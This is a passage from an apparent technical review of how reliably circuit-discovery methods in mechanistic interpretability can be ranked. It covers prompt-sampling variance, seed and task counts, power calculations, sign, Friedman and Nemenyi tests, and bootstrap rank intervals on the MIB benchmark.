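A circuit averaged over prompts stays stable only if the mix of prompts stays the same. For example, if the circuit is limited to two edges, a dataset with 60% A prompts gives edges 1 and 2, while one with 60% B prompts gives edges 3 and 4. The 0.799 figure also excludes SVA, the task with the clear split into two groups.

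Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, since nobody can list every template. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) reported a more encouraging result earlier, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They added sentences such as "Mary was happy" to IOI prompts, so that both names occur at least twice. The circuits they found for two such variants in GPT-2 small reused every head of the original circuit, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. But these variants keep the whole original sentence, so they change the prompt less than a different grammatical construction would.

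Although the variants' circuits were almost the same as the original, the original circuit's faithfulness rose from 0.90 on ordinary IOI prompts to 1.29 on the first variant and 2.59 on the second. The full model did worse on the variants, but the circuit did not. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which stops the heads that detect repeated names from responding to the repetition of "Mary", so they respond only to the repetition of "John".

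### Scores on single prompts

A fixed circuit's score also varies from prompt to prompt, partly because of how faithfulness is calculated. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − f|, where f is faithfulness. For one SVA prompt, it was 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit but rose to around 80 as they added edges. They attribute this to the denominator of f, which is close to zero when the full model's answer barely differs between the clean and corrupted prompts.

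Averaging f across prompts is risky when ranking methods, because one prompt with a tiny denominator can decide which method comes first. Suppose corruption changes the full model's score by 0.80 on one prompt and the circuit's by 0.60, so f = 0.75. On another prompt the changes are 0.01 and 0.05, so f = 5. The second f is much worse, although the circuit is closer to the model there, with a gap of 0.04 rather than 0.20. The average of the two ratios is 2.9, while the ratio of the sums is 0.65/0.81 = 0.80. Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of the sums, which Hanna and colleagues had already used.

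KL divergence has no such denominator, but it still varies across prompt pairs. In 2024, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* paired 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every combination. The human-found IOI circuit had a mean KL divergence of 5.15 from the full model, with a standard deviation of 1.70 and a maximum of 14.64. For the greater-than circuit, the mean was 2.09 and the standard deviation was 1.04. Seven of the ten worst pairs for the docstring circuit shared one corrupted prompt, so a million pairs made from 2,000 prompts provide far less information than a million independent pairs.

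### Different circuits, similar accuracy

Two circuits with few edges in common may do the task equally well. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Each prompt contains six unrelated words, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the right answer is the sixth. They drew words three times from each of four frequency bands and from a mixture weighted by frequency, then ran ACDC on each draw in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

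In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385. But circuits were about as accurate on another draw of prompts as on their own, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017 depending on the model. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of prompt gave almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that the model has several interchangeable routes and that ACDC keeps a different selection of them each time. They also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect two different mechanisms in those models.

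They ran EAP-IG as well, with circuits of the same size as ACDC's:

| Pythia model | Jaccard index between draws, ACDC | Accuracy, ACDC | Accuracy, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

This is the clearest case where the ranking of the methods is stable even though the circuits are not. ACDC's circuits overlap least in the 1.4B model, but its lead there is 0.86, and redrawing the prompts is very unlikely to reverse that. The result covers one task and one circuit size per model. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half the full model's accuracy.

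Similar scores can also mean that the circuits fail in the same way. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues list five circuits from different EAP variants, with 3 to 12 edges. The circuits overlap very little, yet all five disagree with the full model on 69% of prompts and have identical KL divergences. Most likely, none is large enough to affect the output much.

### Thirty seeds per task

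*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) has the best seed design so far. It tests EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing that chooses edges, on ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in pretrained models. Each task had 30 seeds, and each seed determined a sample of 100 prompts that all four methods used to find the circuit. For Edge-SP, which trains a mask, the seed probably also affects the training.

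Every circuit had the same size as the known circuit for its task. The score is the percentage of held-out test prompts on which the circuit gives the full model's answer, or any valid year for greater-than. The acronym task asks for the letters of an acronym, and its circuits consist of eight whole attention heads. These are the results for the pretrained models, with the number of distinct circuits from 30 seeds in brackets:

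| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 90.5 (30) | 98.1 (30) | 94.7 (30) | 85.6 (30) | EAP-IG |
| Greater-than | 95.8 (30) | 99.7 (30) | 98.7 (30) | 99.8 (30) | Edge-SP |
| Docstring | 27.9 (24) | 34.5 (28) | 36.0 (24) | 37.2 (30) | Edge-SP |
| Acronym | 84.3 (6) | 83.0 (4) | 85.5 (6) | 33.1 (30) | ACDC |

On IOI and greater-than, each method found a different circuit with every seed. The ranking of the methods still changes with the task after averaging over many circuits. Edge-SP is first on docstring and last by 50 points on acronym, which is hard to explain by the random sampling of prompts. EAP-IG has the highest mean on all ten InterpBench tasks but on only one of these four, so a very consistent ranking on artificial models didn't carry over to pretrained ones.

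The closer gaps are harder to judge. Geng and colleagues averaged over distinct circuits, not over seeds, so a circuit that turned up 27 times counts as much as one that turned up once. Suppose 27 of EAP-IG's 30 acronym runs gave a circuit scoring 87, and the other three gave three different circuits scoring 81.7 each. The mean over the four distinct circuits would be 83.0, as in the table, but the mean over seeds would be 86.5, above the 85.5 listed for ACDC. ACDC's mean could shift too. The table also has no standard deviations, so readers can't tell whether Edge-SP's lead of 0.1 on greater-than is more than noise.

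Running several seeds and keeping the circuit with the best validation score does not reliably select the circuit with the best test score. When two circuits from the same method were compared on these four tasks, the one with the better KL divergence on validation prompts had the worse test score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, its test score was lower by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 points. With 100 test prompts, each prompt accounts for one point, so some of these reversals are probably noise.

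### From unstable circuits to unstable rankings

A ranking depends on the difference between two scores, and that difference can be much steadier than either score. For methods A and B tested on the same prompts,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. A sample with many easy prompts will usually raise both. Suppose four samples give A scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.60, and give B 0.77, 0.66, 0.86 and 0.58. Each method has a standard deviation of more than 0.12, and error bars drawn separately would overlap almost completely. But A wins on every sample, by 0.02 to 0.04, and the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.01. If each method had its own random prompts, the covariance would be about zero and a lead that small would disappear in the noise.

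Conversely, two methods might each return nearly the same circuit for every sample and still swap ranks between samples if their average scores are almost equal. Neither the Jaccard index between one method's circuits nor the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for it can distinguish these cases.

The studies in this section measured the spread of quite different things:

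| Study | Repeats | Methods | What the reported spread describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | 100 bootstrap resamples | EAP-IG | Overlap between circuits, and their error |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 samples of 1,000 prompts | EAP-IG, CEAP | Overlap, for each method separately |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 10 resamples | EAP-IG, with and without a filter | Scores of single edges |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | 3 draws per kind of prompt | ACDC, with EAP-IG as a check | Overlap and accuracy of ACDC's circuits |
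| Geng and colleagues | 30 seeds per task | EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC, Edge-SP | Score differences between pairs of circuits |

None of these papers reports how much the score difference between two methods varies from one sample to the next. Geng and colleagues come closest, with a bootstrap that resamples test prompts and keeps the two circuits' results on each prompt paired. But they use it to compare two circuits from the same method, or a circuit with the known circuit. For feature methods, Chanin tested four SAE variants over three training seeds and checked whether the same variant kept winning.

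Geng and colleagues' runs already contain the data needed to compare methods. For each seed, one could subtract ACDC's test score from EAP-IG's, counting repeated circuits every time they occur. The resulting 30 paired differences per task would show directly how often a new draw of 100 prompts changes which method scores higher.

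## How many tasks and seeds a ranking claim needs

The claim that method A beats method B can be a named-task claim, which covers only the tasks compared, such as IOI and greater-than, or a general claim, which also covers tasks of that kind that nobody has tried. More seeds help with a named-task claim, since enough draws of prompts can show whether EAP-IG beats ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small. A general claim needs more tasks, because no number of IOI prompts can show which method is better on docstring completion.

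Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show that the reliability of an AI agent leaderboard depends on what it is used to rank. Each entry on these leaderboards combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. They scored reliability from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for an order that would stay the same under new test conditions. Across benchmarks, it ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models alone.

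### The variance of an average gap

Suppose a researcher runs A and B on T tasks, with C corruption distributions per task and S seeds for each, and gives both methods the same prompts. The gap is A's score minus B's. Its average over all these runs has the variance

Var(average gap) = σ²(task)/T + σ²(corruption)/(TC) + σ²(seed)/(TCS)

where σ(task) is the standard deviation, or spread, of the true gap between tasks, σ(corruption) is its spread between corruption rules within a task, and σ(seed) is its spread between seeds when the task and the rule are fixed. Seeds here are draws of prompts, plus training randomness for learned masks.

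Adding tasks shrinks all three terms, while adding seeds shrinks only the last. If a claim covers only the named tasks, the tasks are fixed, so the first term drops out.

Suppose the true gap between methods A and B is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between tasks and 0.05 between seeds, and each task has one fixed corruption rule. With four tasks and ten seeds each, the standard error for a claim about those four tasks is √(0.0025/40) = 0.008. If the measured gap is also 0.05, its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.07. For a claim about tasks in general, the standard error is √(0.01/4 + 0.0025/40) = 0.051, and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15. These 40 runs are therefore enough to conclude that A does better on average on the four tasks, but not to tell which method does better on others.

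### Tasks and seeds for a given gap

A common target is 5% significance with 80% power. If the methods are equally good, the test reports a difference 5% of the time, and if the gap is real, it finds the gap 80% of the time. With the corruption rule fixed, the number of tasks this takes is roughly

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ²(task) + σ²(seed)/S) / gap²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. In the example, one seed per task gives 7.85 × 0.0125/0.0025 = 39.2, so 40 tasks. Ten seeds per task bring this down to 33. Unlimited seeds bring it down to 32 and no further.

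This is a normal approximation that treats the spreads as known. A researcher who has to estimate them from the same data would use a t-test and need about two more tasks.

| Tasks | Chance of finding the gap, one seed | Chance of finding the gap, unlimited seeds | Gap with 80% power, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 17% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 19% | 23% | 0.13 |
| 12 | 34% | 41% | 0.09 |
| 40 | 81% | 89% | 0.05 |

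MIB has four tasks, Hanna and colleagues used six, and Zhang and colleagues used twelve. If the spreads in the example are about right, a comparison on any of these suites would usually miss a gap of 0.05. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap of 0.10 takes 10 tasks and detecting a gap of 0.025 takes 157.

The twelve tasks also provide less evidence than twelve independent tasks would, because some are near-copies. If a suite consisted of six pairs, and the gaps on the two tasks in each pair had a correlation of 0.8, its twelve tasks would provide as much evidence as 12/1.8 = 6.7 independent ones.

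Method A can lead on average and still lose on many tasks. With a gap of 0.05 and a spread of 0.10, A loses on 31% of tasks even when the measurements are perfect. Losing on one task is therefore weak evidence against A's average lead, though the loss matters to anyone who works on that task.

Claims about named tasks take much less compute to test. Eight seeds are enough to detect a gap of 0.05 on one task with a seed spread of 0.05 by the normal approximation, or about ten with a t-test. Detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 50. By default, *CircuitKIT* uses one seed for most purposes and three resamples of the data to check stability. With only three paired gaps, a t-test at the 5% level can't detect an average gap smaller than about 2.5 times their spread, or 0.12 if the spread is 0.05.

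The spread between seeds also depends on the score. Chanin sets the smallest reliable difference between two single-seed scores at 3.93 times the standard deviation over evaluation seeds. This difference was 0.004 for RAVEL's combined score and 0.075 for the part that measures whether an intervention changes the intended attribute, so one seed may be enough for the combined score but far from enough for that part.

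With a fixed number of runs, it's best to spread them over as many tasks as possible. In the example, 40 tasks with one seed each give a variance of 0.00031, while four tasks with ten seeds each give 0.00256, about eight times as much. One seed per task is enough for a general claim because the differences between tasks include the seed noise, so the standard error accounts for both task variation and seed noise.

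Tasks take work to build, however, and this changes the best split. If a new task costs as much as r runs, the most efficient number of seeds per task is about

S = (σ(seed)/σ(task)) · √r

With r = 100 this gives five seeds. The target of 80% power then takes 33 tasks, the same as with ten seeds.

The calculations above use one corruption rule per task, so the conclusion covers only those rules. Nobody seems to have measured how much the gap between two circuit methods varies from rule to rule. If that spread were also 0.10, a claim that covers other rules would need 71 tasks with one rule each, or 40 tasks with five rules each.

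### Claims about more than one model

The formula applies to a single language model. For a claim about language models in general, the variance needs another term, σ²(model)/M, where M is the number of models and σ(model) is the spread of the gap across models. Adding tasks does not reduce this term.

To detect a gap of 0.05 with 80% power, a study needs a total variance of at most 0.00032. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 between models, a study with four models has a variance of 0.0025/4 = 0.00063 from that source alone, about twice the limit. Even with unlimited tasks, it would detect the gap only 52% of the time. It would need at least eight models. MIB has four, and its CMD ranking on Llama is the reverse of the ranking on the other three, so the standard deviation between models is probably not small.

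Hardy and colleagues found a ceiling of this kind in their agent leaderboards. Most of the benchmarks had results for only two or three scaffolds, and even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. Varying the kind of task helped far more. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

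### Two EAP-IG variants on MIB

On MIB, EAP-IG-inputs has a higher average CPR than EAP-IG-activations. These are the gaps between them, from the scores that Mueller and colleagues report:

| Task | Gap in each cell | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.03, 0.00, 1.13, 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MCQA | 0.39, 0.07, 0.26 | 0.24 |
| ARC | −0.17, 0.33, 0.35 | 0.17 |

The simplest test is the sign test, which counts wins and computes the probability of a result at least this lopsided if each method had an even chance of winning. EAP-IG-inputs has nine wins, one loss and one tie across the 11 cells. Without the tie, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1 + 10)/1024 = 0.02, which looks convincing.

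But the sign test assumes independent results, and these cells share tasks and models. Four of the eleven cells use IOI and five use Llama. If the inputs variant happens to work well on IOI, it will tend to win several cells for the same reason. If we count by task instead, it wins all four, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Its win on arithmetic is by 0.01.

No result on four tasks can reach significance at the 5% level in a two-sided sign test. A method that wins all T tasks gets a p-value of 2/2^T, which is 0.125 for four tasks, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six. The test therefore needs at least six tasks, and with six the method has to win them all. With nine tasks, the method can lose one and still reach significance.

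The standard reference for such tests is *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006). It uses the number of datasets as the sample size, however many examples each one contains. Its table of critical values is slightly too lenient, apparently because it relies on a normal approximation. The table lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level, and also 11 out of 14, where the exact p-value is 0.057.

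Six tasks are the minimum for significance, but they give little power. A method that would win on 80% of all tasks has only a 26% chance of winning on all six, and it needs 20 tasks for an 80% chance of a significant result. In GPT-2 small, SCA beats EAP-IG on three groups of tasks and loses on two. If SCA really wins on 60% of tasks, showing this with 80% power would take about 194 independent tasks.

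The sign test ignores the size of each win. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which gives larger differences more weight without assuming a normal distribution. Both tests have the same minimum p-value for a given number of tasks, so the Wilcoxon p-value on these four tasks is also 0.125.

An interval is more informative than either test. The mean of the four task gaps is 0.21 and their standard deviation is 0.166, so the standard error is 0.166/√4 = 0.083. With only four values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.47. On tasks like these, the inputs variant could be anywhere from very slightly worse to much better.

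That interval depends heavily on one cell, IOI on Gemma, where the gap is 1.13. To limit the effect of such extreme scores, MIB's leaderboard also reports an average taken after an S-shaped function maps every score to the range from 0 to 1. On that scale the mean task gap is 0.031, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.062, which still just includes zero.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) treats declining to name a winner as a legitimate result when the data are insufficient, and the same applies to rankings of interpretability methods. It also uses simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to cover every gap on a benchmark at once.

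Four tasks are too few even to estimate how many the next study needs. If the true gap and standard deviation equal the measured ones, about eight tasks would give 80% power. But a standard deviation estimated from four values is very uncertain. Its 95% interval is 0.09 to 0.62, and at the upper end the study would need about 70 tasks. EAP-IG-inputs and plain EAP are even closer on CMD. Their mean gap across tasks is 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.024, so detecting it with the same power would take roughly 170 tasks, though rounding in the published scores makes that figure very approximate.

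The same difficulty has come up with safety benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.251 for a ranking of five models on four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Dropping one benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58.

### Comparing many methods at once

A leaderboard compares many methods, and the usual tool for that is the Friedman test. Rank the k methods on each task, with 1 for the best, and let R(j) be the average rank of method j over T tasks. The statistic is

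χ² = (12T / (k(k + 1))) · (Σ R(j)² − k(k + 1)²/4)

It is zero if all the methods have the same average rank, and it grows as the average ranks move apart. A large value shows that some of the methods differ, without showing which. To find out which, Demšar describes the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

CD = q · √(k(k + 1)/(6T))

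where q depends on the number of methods and is 2.569 for four methods at 5%.

Applied to the CPR scores of four of MIB's baselines, averaged within each task, the test works like this:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.50 |
| EAP | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| NAP-IG | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.25 |

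The statistic is 5.7, below the 7.8 needed for significance at 5%, so a researcher should not go on to compare pairs of methods. With four tasks, the critical difference is 2.35, and two average ranks can differ by at most 3, so the test can separate two methods only if one comes first and the other last on almost every task. To separate methods whose average ranks differ by 1, a study would need 22 tasks with four methods and 184 with ten. *MARS* (2026), which proposes an alternative, notes that the Nemenyi test often misses real differences when there are few datasets.

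In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) raise a more serious objection to this procedure, which is that its result for A and B depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In one of their examples, A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so any sensible test of the two finds no difference. They then add three other methods, two of which always beat A but beat B only on the datasets where B does badly. This puts the average ranks of A and B 1.5 apart, above the threshold of about 1.4, so the test now finds a difference.

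It also happens with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, on 54 datasets, and repeated the comparison with each possible pair of five other classifiers included. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten pairs, although the two versions' scores were the same every time.

This is a problem for an open leaderboard because every new submission could change the result of comparing two older methods. Researchers could also make a new method look better this way, even by accident. Benavoli and colleagues describe someone who enters a new method with several weaker variants of it. Where the new method beats its rival, the variants also beat the rival and lower its rank, but where the rival wins, the variants finish below both methods and leave their ranks unchanged.

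They recommend comparing each pair of methods with a test that uses only those two methods' scores, such as the sign test or Wilcoxon, and then correcting for the number of pairs. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equal and each pair was tested at the 5% level, about two pairs would still look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of pairs. Four methods form six pairs, which lowers the threshold to 0.0083. A sign test then needs at least eight tasks, and with only eight, one method has to win all of them. With ten methods, the minimum is eleven tasks, again with one method winning all of them.

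Holm's procedure is less strict. For m comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Researchers who only want to show that their new method beats nine existing ones should test those nine pairs and ignore the other 36. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* covers the case where every pair matters, as on a leaderboard.

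### Which sources of randomness to vary

In machine learning, running "several seeds" often means varying only the random starting weights. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that this misses most of the variation. They trained ordinary classifiers and similar models on five tasks, changing one source of randomness at a time and using 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the random choices in a hyperparameter search.

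Leaving a source fixed also limits what more runs can achieve. All the runs share that one arbitrary choice, so their errors are correlated. If σ² is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has the variance

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρσ²

If each run has variance σ² and any two runs have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over k runs approaches ρσ² instead of zero as k grows. With ρ = 0.2, even unlimited runs estimate the average no more precisely than five independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as many sources of variation as possible at once. Repeating the hyperparameter search every time would be ideal, but 100 repeats took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for randomising everything else.

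For circuit methods, the closest equivalent is to redraw both the prompts used to find the circuit and those used to score it, and, for learned masks, to change the training seed too. The settings deserve as much attention, because NAP-IG does better on some MIB cells with ten integration steps than with five, and redrawing the prompts at five steps would not have revealed the difference.

Newer work on anomaly detection, the task of spotting unusual data points, supports this. Klüttermann et al. (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, found that the choice of settings and the number of datasets affected rankings far more than random seeds did. Most of the algorithms came first under at least one configuration, but a favourable choice of benchmark could not easily make consistently poor ones competitive.

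*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applies the idea to circuits by testing whether conclusions about a circuit hold up across combinations of discovery objective, ablation type, corruption distribution, metric, threshold, prompt variant and seed. The planned grid had 18,480 combinations, but one objective didn't run, which left 15,840. Of these, 52% produced no circuit under one of the threshold rules, and this happened more often for some metrics than others. A comparison of methods on such a grid would have the same missing-cell problem as the MIB leaderboard. Every combination also uses IOI in GPT-2 small, so for a general claim the grid counts as one task (T = 1).

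### Hand-picked tasks

One can object that σ(task) has no meaning here, because the formula treats tasks as random draws from a population, and nobody sampled IOI or docstring completion from one. Mueller and colleagues chose MIB's tasks deliberately, which is reasonable for a benchmark. They picked two because researchers had studied them extensively and the other two because researchers hadn't, while aiming for a variety of reasoning types, difficulty levels and answer formats.

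Researchers pick tasks that small models can do, that have short answers, and that allow corrupted prompts of the same length, so the tasks are not a random sample. This selection can bias a ranking as well as affect its standard error. If a method happens to suit such tasks, adding 40 more of them will narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate will still be wrong for other kinds of tasks.

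A paper can limit its ranking claim to the tasks it tested. For example, the claim that method A beats method B on IOI, greater-than and SVA in GPT-2 small doesn't depend on results from a wider population of tasks. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) allows for this case, in which a researcher uses every problem in a predefined set and calculates only how many runs each one needs. Bouthillier and colleagues also mention a rule, from Dror and colleagues in 2017, that accepts a new method only if it improves on every dataset, with a correction for multiple tests. The rule works well with few datasets, so it suits circuit papers. Geng and colleagues limit their claims in a similar way, stating that their error rates describe the sets of circuits they evaluated.

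A claim about named tasks gives little guidance to people with a different task, who are much of the audience for a leaderboard. They need a general claim, which requires a defined population of tasks. Researchers could define one with an inclusion rule, such as every behaviour with a one-word answer that the model gets right at least 75% of the time and that has a corrupted version of equal length. They could then list as many such behaviours as they can find and draw tasks from the list at random. The conclusion would apply to that list, which is narrower than "language tasks" but much broader than four named tasks.

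Testing on many tasks would be unusual even outside interpretability. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reports that the number of datasets in a study usually depends on their availability and the computation required, and that many studies never clearly state their inclusion criteria. According to a survey cited in *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022), only 6% of empirical results at NeurIPS and 8% at ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, used more than ten datasets. But testing this widely is feasible, at least for feature methods, since Kantamneni and colleagues have tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets. It would be harder for circuit methods, because every task also needs corrupted prompts.

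## Reporting how stable a ranking is

Most comparisons of circuit methods include too few tasks to settle the order of the leading methods, but researchers can still report which parts of a ranking are stable. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, repeat an argument from the 1990s that no ranking should be published without some measure of its authority, especially when the ranking is disputed.

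MIB makes a good worked example, because Mueller and colleagues give a CMD score for every cell. These are the averages within each task for three leading methods, with ranks in brackets:

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.063 (3) | 0.025 (2) | 0.020 (1) |
| Arithmetic | 0.010 (3) | 0.000 (1.5) | 0.000 (1.5) |
| MCQA | 0.080 (1) | 0.093 (3) | 0.083 (2) |
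| ARC | 0.110 (1) | 0.123 (2) | 0.237 (3) |
| Sum of ranks | 8 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The cell scores have only two decimals, so exact scores could change some close ranks, such as EAP's lead on MCQA.

### Agreement between tasks

Kendall's tau compares two orders by counting pairs of methods. If C pairs are in the same order on both tasks, D pairs are in opposite orders, and there are k methods, then

τ = (C − D) / (k(k − 1)/2)

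Kendall's τ ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite orders. The three methods rank in opposite orders on IOI and ARC, so τ is −1. On MCQA and ARC, two of the three pairs of methods are in the same order, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If there are no ties, (τ + 1)/2 is the share of pairs in the same order, which follows from a formula in *Signal and Noise* (2025). For example, a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs match.

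Kendall's tau suits short, complete rankings because each disagreement between two rankings is a pair of methods in reversed order. But it counts a swap at the top the same as a swap at the bottom. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), which compares three air-pollution forecasting models, therefore reports changes of winner separately.

Listing the pairs that changed places also helps, because one close pair can keep τ below 1 long after the rest of the order has settled. *STRABLE* (2026) proves that the rankings from two large, independent benchmarks drawn from the same source disagree less as the benchmarks grow, at a rate that depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart.

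Kendall's W measures agreement across any number of tasks. Add up each method's ranks over T tasks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 12S / (T²(k³ − k))

W is 1 when every task gives the same order and 0 when all the rank sums are equal. The rank sums are 8, 8.5 and 7.5, so S = 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and W = 6/384, or about 0.02. Random orders would average 1/T, which is 0.25 for four tasks, so the rankings on these tasks agree less than random orders do on average. EAP ranks last on IOI and arithmetic but first on MCQA and ARC. The missing decimals could raise W to as much as 0.19, which is still below 0.25.

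NAP-IG, information flow routes and the random baseline rank fourth, fifth and sixth on every task, so their rank sums are 16, 20 and 24. Including them raises S to 248.5, W to 0.89, and the τ between IOI and ARC from −1 to 0.6. The order of the top three methods still varies just as much between tasks, but a reader who saw only the W of 0.89 would think the ranking was nearly the same on every task.

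A paper should therefore report agreement for the leading methods separately. It also needs a rule for which methods count as leading, such as every method whose plausible ranks include first place. Otherwise the authors could choose whichever group gives the W they prefer.

### Intervals for ranks

A bootstrap estimates how much the order depends on the tasks and prompts in the benchmark. Each round has three steps:

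1. Draw tasks at random with replacement, as many as the benchmark has.
2. Within each drawn task, draw prompts with replacement, and score every method on the same prompts.
3. Average the scores over tasks and rank the methods.

A method's rank interval is the range of ranks it gets over many rounds. Researchers skip the first step if their claim is only about named tasks. If the claim should also hold for new samples of the prompts used to find the circuits, they have to rerun the methods in every round, which takes much more compute.

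MIB's table has no scores for single prompts, so it supports only the task step. Four tasks allow 4⁴ = 256 equally likely resamples, few enough to work through completely. The results below use the mean CMD, with tied methods sharing the places they occupy:

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 34% | 60% | 6% |
| EAP-IG-activations | 30% | 3% | 67% |

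EAP-IG-inputs has the best mean on the real benchmark, but it comes first in only a third of the resamples. It beats EAP in 59% of them and EAP-IG-activations in 68%. EAP-IG-activations is rarely second, because it nearly always comes first when a resample leaves out ARC and nearly always comes last otherwise. In 28 of the 256 resamples, EAP comes first with a lead of less than 0.001 over EAP-IG-inputs, which could be due to rounding. If the unrounded scores reversed the order in all 28, EAP-IG-inputs would come first in 45% of the resamples.

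These shares would justify placing all three methods in one tied group, or tier. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) form tiers from 80% rank intervals, which cut off up to a tenth of the resamples at each end. Methods go into the same tier if at least one rank lies in all their intervals. Here the intervals are 1 to 2 for EAP-IG-inputs and 1 to 3 for the other two methods, so all three include ranks 1 and 2.

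Large leaderboards have the same problem. Xu and colleagues resampled SWE-bench Verified, which has 173 entries scored on 500 software-engineering problems. The two tied leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the top tier had 13 entries. They also estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high, because whoever comes first has usually had some luck. This bias can also affect MIB's public leaderboards, even though they score entries on private test sets.

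The share of resamples that A wins is not the probability that A is better. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A leads by one standard error on the benchmark's prompts by chance. The bootstrap resamples are centered on that lead, so A wins about 84% of them instead of half. Hall and Miller proved that more data doesn't fix this when methods are tied or almost tied.

Their remedy is to draw smaller resamples. With a quarter as many prompts per resample, the noise doubles and A's share falls to about 69%. With a hundredth as many, the share falls to 54%. Smaller resamples also make small real differences harder to detect. Xu and colleagues use this kind of bootstrap, drawing 268 of the 500 problems each time. It could work for the thousands of prompts in a task like IOI, but four tasks are too few to subsample usefully. Even an ordinary bootstrap over four tasks is crude, and it understates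 the standard error of the mean by about 13%.

Statisticians have also built rank intervals directly from score differences. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed a method for this, and Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe software that carries it out. It starts with intervals for the difference between each pair of methods, wide enough to cover all the true differences at once. For each method, it then counts how many rivals are clearly better and how many are clearly worse:

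lowest rank number = 1 + clearly better rivals

highest rank number = k − clearly worse rivals

Suppose method B is compared with five others. If one is clearly better than B, three are clearly worse, and the last could be either, B's rank is 2 or 3. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same idea to language models and calls a pair unresolved if the interval for the difference between them includes zero.

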